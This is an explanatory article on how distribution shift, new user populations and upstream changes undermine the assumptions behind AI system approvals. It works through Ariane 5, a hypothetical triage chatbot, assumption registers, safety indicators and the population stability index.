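# When the world changes after approval: distribution shift, new users and the assumptions behind AI system approvals

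## What an approval assumes about the world

An approval of an AI system is a decision by a regulator, a deploying organisation or a developer that people may use the system under stated conditions. Examples include a regulator's clearance of a medical device, a bank's validation of a credit model and a software company's decision to release a chatbot. The legal forms differ, but the reasoning is much the same. Someone tests the system on certain inputs, with certain users and on top of certain other software, and concludes from the results that it will perform acceptably in ordinary use.

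The conclusion behind an approval depends on ordinary use resembling the trial in the respects that matter, many of which lie outside the system. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, older patients may start using an app that its developer tested on students, or a supplier may replace the language model underneath a product. The evidence behind the approval may then no longer support it, even though the system's owner has changed nothing. An environmental assumption is a statement about the world outside the system that must be true for the approval's reasoning to hold. Every approval has some, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

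### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to achieve, has been able to state this exactly since the 1990s. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate it with a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo's main requirement is that entries never exceed payments, but the software that controls the turnstile cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The programmer therefore needs a specification that mentions only those events. Its central clause is roughly that once there have been as many pushes as coins, the software must lock the barrier in less than 760 milliseconds.

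Facts about the turnstile connect the specification to the requirement. A visitor has to push before entering, the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through, and a locked barrier does not move. Hydraulic damping in the mechanism also guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again, which is where the figure of 760 comes from. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

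E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assertions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment.

If the damper wears out and a second visitor can push after 500 milliseconds, a controller that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but people get into the zoo free. Testing the controller against the specification would not reveal the problem. Jackson distinguishes this kind of failure from programming error, because the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification, yet the result may still be disastrous.

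The same analysis applies to a hypothetical triage chatbot, built on a third-party model, that advises patients how urgently to seek care. The requirement is that people who need emergency care get it in time. This depends on patients and ambulances, but the chatbot handles only text, so its specification might be that it advises calling an ambulance when a message describes signs of an emergency. The assumptions connecting the specification to the requirement are that patients describe what they feel, write in a language the model handles well, and act on the advice, that an ambulance comes, and that the supplier has not changed the model since the tests.

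Machine learning complicates the scheme because nobody writes S out in full. The system's behaviour comes from data, and in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that the assumptions about its surroundings then tend to stay implicit. They searched simulated street scenes for conditions under which an automated braking system failed even though the scene was within its intended range. They found failures with children who appeared small to the camera, with people crossing from left to right, and in poor weather. In an approval, a test result usually takes the place of the missing specification, for example that the assistant caught 90% of urgent cases in a sample of past patients. Relying on that result assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

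### Ariane 5

The classic example of a failed assumption is the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and motion. The system's design, particularly its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 5's predecessor, Ariane 4.

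One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch. On the earlier rockets, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the routine, but the project kept it so that the rockets would have software in common. The routine calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion failed about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The back-up unit shut down, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The main computer then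 processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80%. They judged that these values either had a physical limit or had a large safety margin. That judgement was sound for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but it depended on the flight path, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the tests of the unit did not include it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software stand-in for the unit, in part because the real one counted as fully qualified. The assumption was recorded in a mass of documents,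 but in the Board's words it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers.

The software was also at fault. The Board attributed the failure to specification and design errors, and it criticised the rule that any software exception should stop the processor, when the unit could have kept sending its best estimate. A more tolerant design would have relied on a weaker assumption about the trajectory. Still, Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence about its own flight path, and the Board saw a definite risk in treating previous use as validation for Ariane 5. It recommended reviewing all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values that the equipment supplies.

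The Ariane 5 failure followed a decision to move software to a new vehicle, but an assumption can also fail without any such decision. The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* recounts the landing of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software blocked reverse thrust in the air, and it treated the plane as on the ground only if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, the wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight. For several seconds the software blocked the thrust reversers, as specified, even though the plane was on the runway, and the plane overran it.

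### Inputs, users and upstream dependencies

An AI system's environmental assumptions fall into three groups, according to what might change: the inputs, the users, or the components that the system depends on but someone else controls. The same chapter gives an example of each, based on a smartwatch that detects falls and calls for help.

The developers of the fall-detection watch assumed that falls recorded in one network of senior homes would resemble falls elsewhere. This is an assumption about inputs, and it could fail for people living at home, who may have plush carpets that change the pattern of acceleration in a fall. The developers also assumed that a wearer who presses the button for "no fall" has not fallen, but some people who fall are embarrassed and do not want help. This is an assumption about the user population, meaning who uses a system, what they want from it and how they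 use it. The watch also needs phone service to summon help, and bad weather can interrupt that service. Phone service is an upstream dependency, as are third-party models, data feeds, scanners and software tools.

The families overlap. A camera that starts to blur is an upstream fault, but it also changes the model's inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several such faults among the causes of changed input data, including a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The families are useful mainly because they indicate whether to look at the data, the people or the suppliers.

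The system itself can also cause the change. Jackson insists that E must describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running, and he warns that the machine's effects on human habits are notoriously hard to predict. After several false alarms while gardening, wearers of the watch may take it off to garden. Patients who learn that the words "chest pain" get a quicker response from a triage assistant may start using them.

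### Three kinds of distribution shift

For a system that learned from data, many of these changes take the form of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which someone tested the system and the data it now meets. Write x for an input and y for the correct answer. For the triage assistant, x is a patient's message and y is whether the case is urgent. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of the two, and probability theory allows two ways of factoring it:

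P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

In the first factoring, P(x) is the mix of messages that arrive, and P(y|x) is the chance that a patient who sends a particular message is an urgent case. In the second, P(y) is the share of urgent cases among all patients, and P(x|y) describes what urgent and non-urgent patients write. Each kind of shift moves one factor:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. In the flu season more messages mention fever, but a given message means what it meant before.
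- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Urgent cases become rarer or more common, while patients with each condition describe it as they always did.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. A new disease arrives, and a message about fever and a rash that used to mean "wait and see" now means "go to hospital".

According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind of distribution shift to adapt to, because it changes P(y|x), which is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

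Which factoring to use depends on whether x causes y or y causes x. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, contrast credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, with medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. They confine covariate shift to problems of the fraud type and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, to problems of the medical type. In a medical problem, concept shift then means that P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same, as when a disease starts to produce different symptoms but remains equally common.

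The restriction matters in practice. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so when urgent cases become rarer, a given message is also less likely to come from an urgent case. An analyst who examined only P(y|x) would report a concept shift, even though each disease still presents in the same way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found contradictory published definitions of covariate shift, including one in which P(y|x) is the part that changes, so anyone who records a shift by name should also record the formula.

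A real change can combine different kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a case in which the new probability of each pair of input x and correct answer y equals the old one multiplied by a function of x and a function of y. This amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. Even under that restriction, new inputs without their correct answers are not enough to identify which shift has taken place. Tasche writes that without an assumption about the kind of shift, such inputs cannot support meaningful predictions. The claim that only the mix of patients has changed is therefore an environmental assumption and, like any other, needs evidence.

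### A fall in prevalence

Label shift can undermine an approval while the model performs exactly as before. Suppose the triage assistant raises an alarm for each case it rates as urgent, and a nurse then phones the patient. Its sensitivity, the share of urgent cases that set off an alarm, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-urgent cases that do not, is 95%. The hospital approves it for a clinic where 10% of patients are urgent cases. Later the hospital puts a link to the assistant on its public website, and the prevalence falls to 2%. If π is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are correct is

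0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

For every 10,000 patients the numbers work out as follows.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 450 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |
| Urgent cases among patients with no alarm | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

Roughly one alarm in four is now genuine, down from two in three. Nurses who make three pointless calls for every useful one may well start delaying the calls. Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, because each describes the model's behaviour within one group of patients, and pure label shift changes only the groups' relative sizes. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, so a team that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

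Whether the approval still stands depends on what the hospital assumed. If it expected nurses to respond promptly because most alarms are genuine, that assumption is now false. If it assumed that fewer than 2% of patients who get no alarm would turn out to be urgent cases, that assumption now holds by a wider margin. Both conclusions hold only if urgent cases look the same on the website as at the clinic. If urgent patients use the website earlier in their illness, when their symptoms are vaguer, sensitivity will probably fall as well.

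### Shifts that do no harm

Some shifts improve a system's performance. If the assistant is right about 98% of sore throats and 85% of abdominal pains, and receives equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 91.5%. If winter brings four sore throats for every abdominal pain, accuracy rises to 95.4% through covariate shift alone. Shifts can also be harmless, as most differences between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 were for the inertial unit. Its makers had tested it against environmental factors beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to produce, and the Board ruled out noise and vibration as causes. The difference that caused the failure was the flight path, which the unit's tests had left out.

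A system can also fail within its stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, from the part of that domain which the training data cover. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear too seldom in the training data for the model to recognise it. If a new route has many such signs, the car is still within its approved conditions, but its test results no longer describe its performance.

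When a shift makes an assumption false, the approval loses its justification, but the system may still be safe. In Jackson's formula, E and S together are sufficient for R but not necessary. If the zoo's damper weakens from 760 milliseconds to 600, but the controller happens to lock the barrier within 300, still nobody gets in free. However, the approval no longer gives a reason to believe this, and someone has to measure the controller and build a new argument on that measurement.

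An approval should therefore assume as little as possible. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes that designers look for the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the specification and that the system can check while it runs. These two aims conflict, and according to the paper, designers may have to settle for a stronger assumption because it is easier to monitor. For example, "The share of patients over 75 stays within two points of the test sample" takes a minute to check each month, but it will often be false when nothing is wrong. "The assistant catches at least 90% of urgent cases among patients over 75" is much closer to what the hospital needs to know, but checking it requires finding out what happened to those patients.

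## Writing the assumptions down so they can be checked

To monitor an assumption, someone first has to write it down in a form that a measurement could contradict. For example, they could replace "the users are typical patients", which no figure would show to be false, with "at most 25% of users are 65 or over".

An approval's assumptions are best looked for in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the case shows otherwise. Assumptions belong to the scope, and the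 paper sketches a checkable scope for a large language model. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond these limits, the developer has to prepare a new case. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should similarly state when their justification would lapse.

Critics of safety cases argue that a good one is so hard to write and review that the document gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. But finding assumptions requires only a document that sets out the claims one by one, and a bank's validation report or a developer's release memo can do that too.

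For vehicles and aircraft, much of the scope is written as an operational design domain. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft taxiing by itself at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and with no crosswind. Airport staff can measure all of these conditions. A chatbot's scope has to describe its users, their messages and the software it runs on.

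### The triage assistant's test

The triage assistant and its data are invented for this example. Suppose the hospital tested the assistant on 2,000 past conversations that clinicians had labelled with the correct urgency, and counted a conversation as under-triaged if the assistant advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

| Users | Conversations | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
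| Under 65 | 1,600 | 32 | 2% |
| 65 and over | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| All | 2,000 | 64 | 3.2% |

The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 2.4% to 4.0%. The approval requires the upper end to be below 5%, so the assistant passes. The rate is a share of all conversations, urgent or not, so it differs from the share of urgent cases that the assistant misses.

### From a claim to a measurable range

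The hospital can turn this evidence into a list of assumptions. For each claim, it asks what must be true outside the system for the claim to hold, and states the answer as a measurable range. It then ranks the assumptions by how much the conclusion depends on them.

The main claim is that the assistant will under-triage fewer than 5% of the people who use it. We can find what this assumes about the outside world by supposing that the hospital counted correctly but the rate among real users is still 7%, and asking why. Perhaps more of them are old than in the test, or some write in Polish, or the supplier has replaced the model. The claim assumes that none of these is true.

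Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, do this systematically. They go through the evidence, assumptions, context and justifications in a safety case and look for conditions whose change would invalidate the argument. If the case describes the training data for a speech recogniser as adult voices, the recogniser needs a monitor that detects when a speaker is not an adult. In another example, a vehicle component classifies an object with an accuracy of 0.87, which is acceptable in the safety case because the vehicle meets that object only once in 10 hours. The component would then misclassify it about once every 77 hours. If the vehicle met the object every hour, there would be a misclassification about every 8 hours at the same accuracy. Picardi and colleagues propose to monitor this by counting how often the component reports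 the object. That count will be too low if the component starts to miss the object altogether, so an independent count would be safer.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend listing the simplifications, or idealisations, in a safety argument and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. They tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and rated this step among the most valuable additions to ordinary safety-case practice.

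The triage assistant's approval makes one such simplification by assuming that the clinicians' labels are correct. Suppose the clinicians and the assistant both missed the same 20 urgent cases among the 2,000 conversations. The true number of errors would be 84, and the upper end of the interval would be 5.1%, which fails the criterion. The labels are therefore accurate enough only if both missed an urgent case in less than about 1% of conversations. A second clinician can check this once, on a sample, and it needs no monitoring afterwards because the old labels won't change.

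### Configuration as an assumption

People easily forget to list the configuration in which they tested a system (the interface, instructions, filters and search settings). A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows why this matters. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about one in three were. One answer gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

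Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send questions to a model, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists the company's election safeguards, which include a banner that directs voters to an outside information service and web searches for current information. The objection was plausible, because a model that answers from memory can easily get a deadline wrong that a search would have got right. However, the nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them comparable.

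Meta had made a similar objection in February 2024, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Researchers had tested Meta's Llama 2, which the company pointed out was a model for developers. When Meta put the same questions to its consumer product, most of the answers directed users to official sources.

The objection also applies in the other direction. If a supplier's safeguards operate only on its own website, good results there are weak evidence about a product that another company builds on the API, such as the triage assistant. The hospital has to record the settings it tested. If it ever wants to apply results from one interface to another, a comparison like the nonprofit's is the right kind of evidence.

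### The assumption register

An assumption register is a maintained list of environmental assumptions, each with its evidence, permitted range, monitor, owner and agreed response. The hospital's register might have eight entries, starting with those the conclusion depends on most.

| Assumption | Evidence | Permitted range | Monitor | Owner | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version: the supplier runs the model that the hospital tested | Version number in the test log | No change | Version number on every reply | Software lead | Return to the tested version or suspend the assistant |
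| Configuration: instructions, filters and search settings match the test | Saved settings | No change | Automatic comparison every night | Software lead | Restore the settings |
| Human follow-up: a nurse phones patients whom the assistant tells to wait | Trial in which nurses phoned 92% within two hours | At least 90% within two hours | Call log, weekly | Head of nursing | Admit fewer users until the nurses catch up |
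| Complaints: patients of a given age have the same complaints as in the test | Complaint codes for the 2,000 conversations | No complaint's share moves by more than 5 points | Complaint codes, monthly | Clinical safety officer | Label a new sample |
| Age mix: most users are under 65 | 20% aged 65 or over in the test | At most 25% aged 65 or over | Stated ages, weekly | Clinical safety officer | Recalculate the error rate |
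| Languages: patients write in English | Test entirely in English | At most 0.5% in other languages | Language detector, weekly | Product manager | Direct other languages to the phone line |
| Retrieval sources: the assistant looks up only guidelines that clinicians have reviewed | Record of the review | No unreviewed page | Nightly comparison with the reviewed copies | Guidelines editor | Block the page until someone reviews it |
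| Conversation length: conversations are no longer than in the test | Longest test conversation had 20 messages | At most 20 messages | Message counter | Product manager | Hand over to a nurse |

The evidence column matters most when something goes wrong. Picardi and colleagues expect people rather than software to assess what a change means for the safety case, and those people need to know why the monitor exists. If a new clinical safety officer finds that older people make up 27% of users and the record gives only a limit of 25%, the officer can't tell whether the excess is trivial or serious.

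The limits for age and language come from the test data. Given error rates of 2% and 8%, the upper end of the interval would reach 5% once about 33% of users were 65 or over. Nobody tested other languages, so the cautious course is to count every conversation in another language as an error. If these made up 1% of conversations, the upper end would be 4.9%. Limits of 30% and 1% would each keep the upper end below 5% separately, but if both shares reached their limits together, it would be 5.7%. The hospital therefore has to divide one safety margin between the two assumptions. Limits of 25% and 0.5% keep the upper end at 4.8% even when both shares reach them.

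The hospital can rank the assumptions by how much the conclusion would change if each one failed by a plausible amount. The entries for the model and its settings come first because a change to either could invalidate the whole test. Human follow-up comes next because the hospital tolerates an error rate of nearly 5% only if a nurse will correct the advice in time. Among 1,000 conversations, the assistant under-triages about 32 patients. If nurses reach 90% of them in time, about 3 remain with the wrong advice. If nurses reach only half, 16 do, a fivefold increase in harm with no change in the assistant's error rate. By comparison, a rise in the share of older users from 20% to 25% raises the error rate only from 3.2% to 3.5%. Conversation length comes last because the software can enforce the limit.

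### Tying measurements to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety cases to include safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A violation of the threshold shows that the claim may be false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a claim can still be false when its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, the age mix of patients may match the test exactly while under-triage rises because older patients have started to ask about different illnesses.

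UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of it. For the triage assistant, a lagging indicator is the number of patients who arrive by ambulance after the assistant told them to wait. A leading indicator is the share of calls in which the nurse overrules the assistant. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what then happened. It also requires developers to record which configuration each measurement belongs to. Otherwise a team might average the error rates of two model versions and get a figure that describes neither.

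Denney and Pai show in more detail how to link measurements to individual claims and assumptions. A measure is something that can be observed directly, such as each user's age. A metric is calculated from measures, such as the share of users who are 65 or over. An indicator adds a threshold and an amount of exposure, for instance at most 25% over the last 1,000 conversations. Their software links each indicator to the claim, assumption or safeguard it concerns, and shows the indicator in red when its condition no longer holds.

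Denney and Pai's worked example, with illustrative figures, is the self-taxiing aircraft. One safeguard disengages the camera-based position estimate when the estimate goes wrong. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability was 75%. Operators then made it act later, to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and it failed in 4 of the next 10 taxi runs. They add the new results to the old ones, which gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. They also use the new runs to update an assumption about the environment, raising the estimated frequency of hard-to-see runway markings from 5% to 6.7% of runs. Together the two changes raise the calculated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

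The official risk category remains "low" because the categories are broad, but the ratio of the new probability to the approved one is about 1.5, which shows that the risk has increased. When the operators also relax a second safeguard, the ratio reaches 15 and the risk exceeds the approved target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. The hospital can rank its own entries by the same ratio, which was 5 for the failure of half the nurses' calls and 1.1 for the older user population.

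Adding new results to old ones can hide a recent change, because the calculation treats all 42 results as draws with one fixed probability of success. The safeguard worked in only 6 of the last 10 runs, but the 32 older tests pull the estimate up. Denney and Pai caution that users of the method must recheck its statistical preconditions as data accumulate. A team that suspects a shift should look at the recent results separately.

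Denney and Pai call the gradual loosening of safeguards "practical drift" and distinguish it from changes in the surroundings. The hospital's follow-up calls could drift in this way. On busy days nurses might phone after four hours instead of two, and if nothing bad happens for weeks, four hours becomes normal. Anyone checking the call log would notice the delay long before it led to an injury.

### The safety frameworks of AI developers

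The largest AI developers have published policies for managing catastrophic risks, usually called frontier safety frameworks, and most leave key assumptions unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

The assessors asked whether each framework sets out the assumptions behind the measures meant to show that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm by its own actions. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less, which is the score for a bare mention. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because its framework acknowledges such assumptions, though it does not list them for particular measures. The assessors also asked whether developers track changes in the outside world, including changes in who uses the AI,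 and again ten of the 12 scored 10% or less. Most of the frameworks tie their safeguards to what the model can do and contain little about who is using it or how the world around it has changed.

Stelling and colleagues also compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 named the information that would be used for monitoring after release, such as misuse incidents and continued tests of the safeguards, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". Under version 2.0, the company would update its safety cases in light of new findings. Under version 3.0, it may do so if it considers this necessary. Similar changes to a register would make its description of monitoring vague and the response to new findings optional.

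The scores cover only published frameworks, and a company may keep a thorough register that outsiders never see. The assessors had to use judgement, and they took their standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. Some frameworks have changed since they were scored, including Anthropic's in February 2026. Even so, an outsider can't tell from most of these documents what event would make an approval lapse.

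Customers have the same difficulty. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models do not give customers a safety case for the model to use as the basis for their own. The hospital therefore has to work out what its supplier assumed about users, languages and safeguards.

### Assumptions that nobody has thought of

A register will omit any assumptions that nobody thought of, and those may be the dangerous ones. The first challenge Ratiu and colleagues raise against their own scheme is that, in an open and changing world, there may be no set of indicators that is enough to reveal when a safety case has become invalid. Developers do little to address this problem, since nine of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% for commitments to look for unknown risks, and none scored above 10%.

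Many assumptions that later cause failures are already known to someone, so the objection is weaker than it looks. The engineers behind Ariane 5's guidance software had examined the variable that later overflowed and had decided to leave it unprotected. They had no entry that listed the permitted range, and nobody was required to compare that range with the new flight path.

When assumptions really are unknown, reviewers can search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. They can do this by adding "unless" to each step. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is turbulence higher up. In the hospital's case, a nurse's call corrects bad advice unless the patient doesn't answer the phone. The follow-up entry therefore measures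 the wrong thing, and the hospital should count the calls that patients answer.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 works and designed a standard card for recording a defeater. It has fields for the underlying assumption, the event that triggers the problem, the monitoring, the remedy and the remaining risk, so a completed card supplies most of a register entry. In one of their examples, a drone detects other aircraft by combining radio signals, radar and cameras. The safety argument relied on the sensors to back each other up. In glare or broken cloud, their readings conflicted, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The hidden assumption was that sensor noise is the same in every environment.

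Another team with a similar drone can start from that card. Reviewing incidents also helps, because an assumption that nobody at one organisation has thought of may already have failed at another. Gohar and colleagues name databases of drone and AI incidents as sources, and have published a collection of cards for others to use. A hospital buying a triage chatbot could likewise start with the complaints and injuries that other hospitals have recorded.

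Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make its case look robust. They have not yet studied how practitioners use the cards.

Ratiu and colleagues instead propose monitoring the indicators themselves, using eight additional indicators. Two detect missing warnings, when a loss occurs or a high-level claim fails although no indicator lower in the argument had crossed its threshold. Three detect problems with analysis, when new violations arrive before staff have dealt with the old ones, staff can't find a cause, or violations recur without revealing any pattern. The last three detect failed responses, when a fix does not stop the violations, a restriction does not stop them, or revised indicators still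 give no warning.

The first of these is the most direct test for an unknown assumption, but it needs care when the approval already tolerates errors. In 10,000 conversations, the triage assistant would under-triage about 320 patients even if every assumption held, so a single case doesn't show that an assumption is missing. If nurses find 600 cases while all eight entries are within range, the register is probably missing an entry. By then, many patients will have had bad advice. Ratiu and colleagues also had not yet tested their indicators in practice. The possibility of unknown assumptions is therefore a reason to leave a margin in the approval criterion and to measure outcomes directly, whatever the register contains.

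Barrett and colleagues add a separate list, where decision-makers record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The hospital would first record that it does not know why the assistant's error rate is four times as high for older patients. If the cause is that older patients take more medicines, younger patients on several medicines are also at risk, and the hospital should be monitoring prescriptions instead of age.

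## Detecting change in the inputs

Three entries in the triage assistant's register (age mix, complaints and languages) concern the patients and what they write. The hospital can check these without knowing whether the assistant's advice was right, which is useful because the right answer often comes late or never. A bank that uses a scoring model to make loans may wait 12 months to learn which customers defaulted. In the meantime, banks compare their current customers with those whose data they used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

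### Reference, window, representation and test

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write this kind of comparison as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where P_ref is the distribution of a reference sample, P_cur is the distribution in a window of recent inputs, δ measures the difference between them and ε is the threshold for an alarm. To use it, the hospital has to make four choices.

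A check for changes in the inputs should normally take its reference sample from the evidence behind the approval, here the 2,000 test conversations. If it compared each month with the month before, it could miss a slow change, such as a rise in the share of older users from 20% to 60% over 20 months, which averages only two percentage points a month.

A larger window reduces noise but takes the hospital longer to fill. If 20% of users are 65 or over, their share in a window of 50 conversations will often be between 9% and 31% by chance. In a window of 1,000, it will usually be between 17.5% and 22.5%. The window should also cover whole weeks if, say, older patients tend to write on weekday mornings.

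The representation is whatever the hospital records about each input, such as an age group, a complaint code or the assistant's own output. A change in something the hospital doesn't record can't trigger an alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn against watching only a model's average output, because two changes can offset each other. For example, the assistant might send the same share of patients to hospital as before, even though more patients are old and fewer have chest pain.

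Last comes the test, which turns the two samples into a number and compares it with a threshold.

### The population stability index

The usual number in banking is the population stability index. The analyst divides the inputs into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j / q_j)

where q_j is the share of group j in the reference sample, P_j is its share in the current window and the sum runs over all groups. The index is zero when the shares are identical. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

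Suppose the share of the triage assistant's users who are 65 or over rises from 20% to 60%. The index is

(0.60 − 0.20) ln(0.60 / 0.20) + (0.40 − 0.80) ln(0.40 / 0.80) = 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72

This is far above 0.25, and the alarm is justified. If each age group's error rate is the same as in the test, the overall rate has risen from 3.2% to 5.6%, and the approval requires less than 5%.

The customary thresholds are worse at detecting smaller changes. The limit in the register is 25% of users aged 65 or over, and at that share the index is only 0.014. At 33%, where the upper end of the interval for the error rate reaches 5%, the index is 0.09, which still counts as no substantial change.

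A small group with a high error rate is even harder to notice. Suppose that patients who write in a language absent from the test make up 1% of users in the first month and 3% a year later. The index is infinite when a group is missing from one of the samples, so the hospital can't use the test conversations as its reference and has to compare the later users with the first month's. The index is then 0.02, well inside the stable range. But if the assistant under-triages 60% of these patients and 3.2% of everyone else, the overall under-triage rate rises from 3.8% to 4.9%, and the upper end of its interval is above 5%.

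Du Pisanie and colleagues review several alternatives to the index. One is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group and so gives the part of the distribution that both samples have in common. Another is the largest relative change in any group. The three measures give different pictures of the two changes:

| | Users of 65 and over, 20% to 60% | Untested language, 1% to 3% |
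|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | 60% | 98% |
| Largest relative change | 200% | 200% |
| Effect on the error rate | +2.4 points | +1.1 points |

Of these measures, only the largest relative change gives warning about the language group. It would give the same warning if a group grew from 0.01% to 0.03% of users, which would hardly matter. None of the measures includes an error rate, so none can distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one of the same size. The register's 0.5% limit for other languages works better because the hospital derived it from the effect on the error rate.

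The usual thresholds also do not account for the amount of data. When nothing has changed, the index is on average about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of groups and n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With two age groups, 2,000 test conversations and 1,000 recent ones, the index would exceed 0.006 by chance only about one time in 20. By that standard, a rise to 25% older users is a clear change. With ten groups and only 50 recent conversations, the index would average about 0.18 by chance alone.

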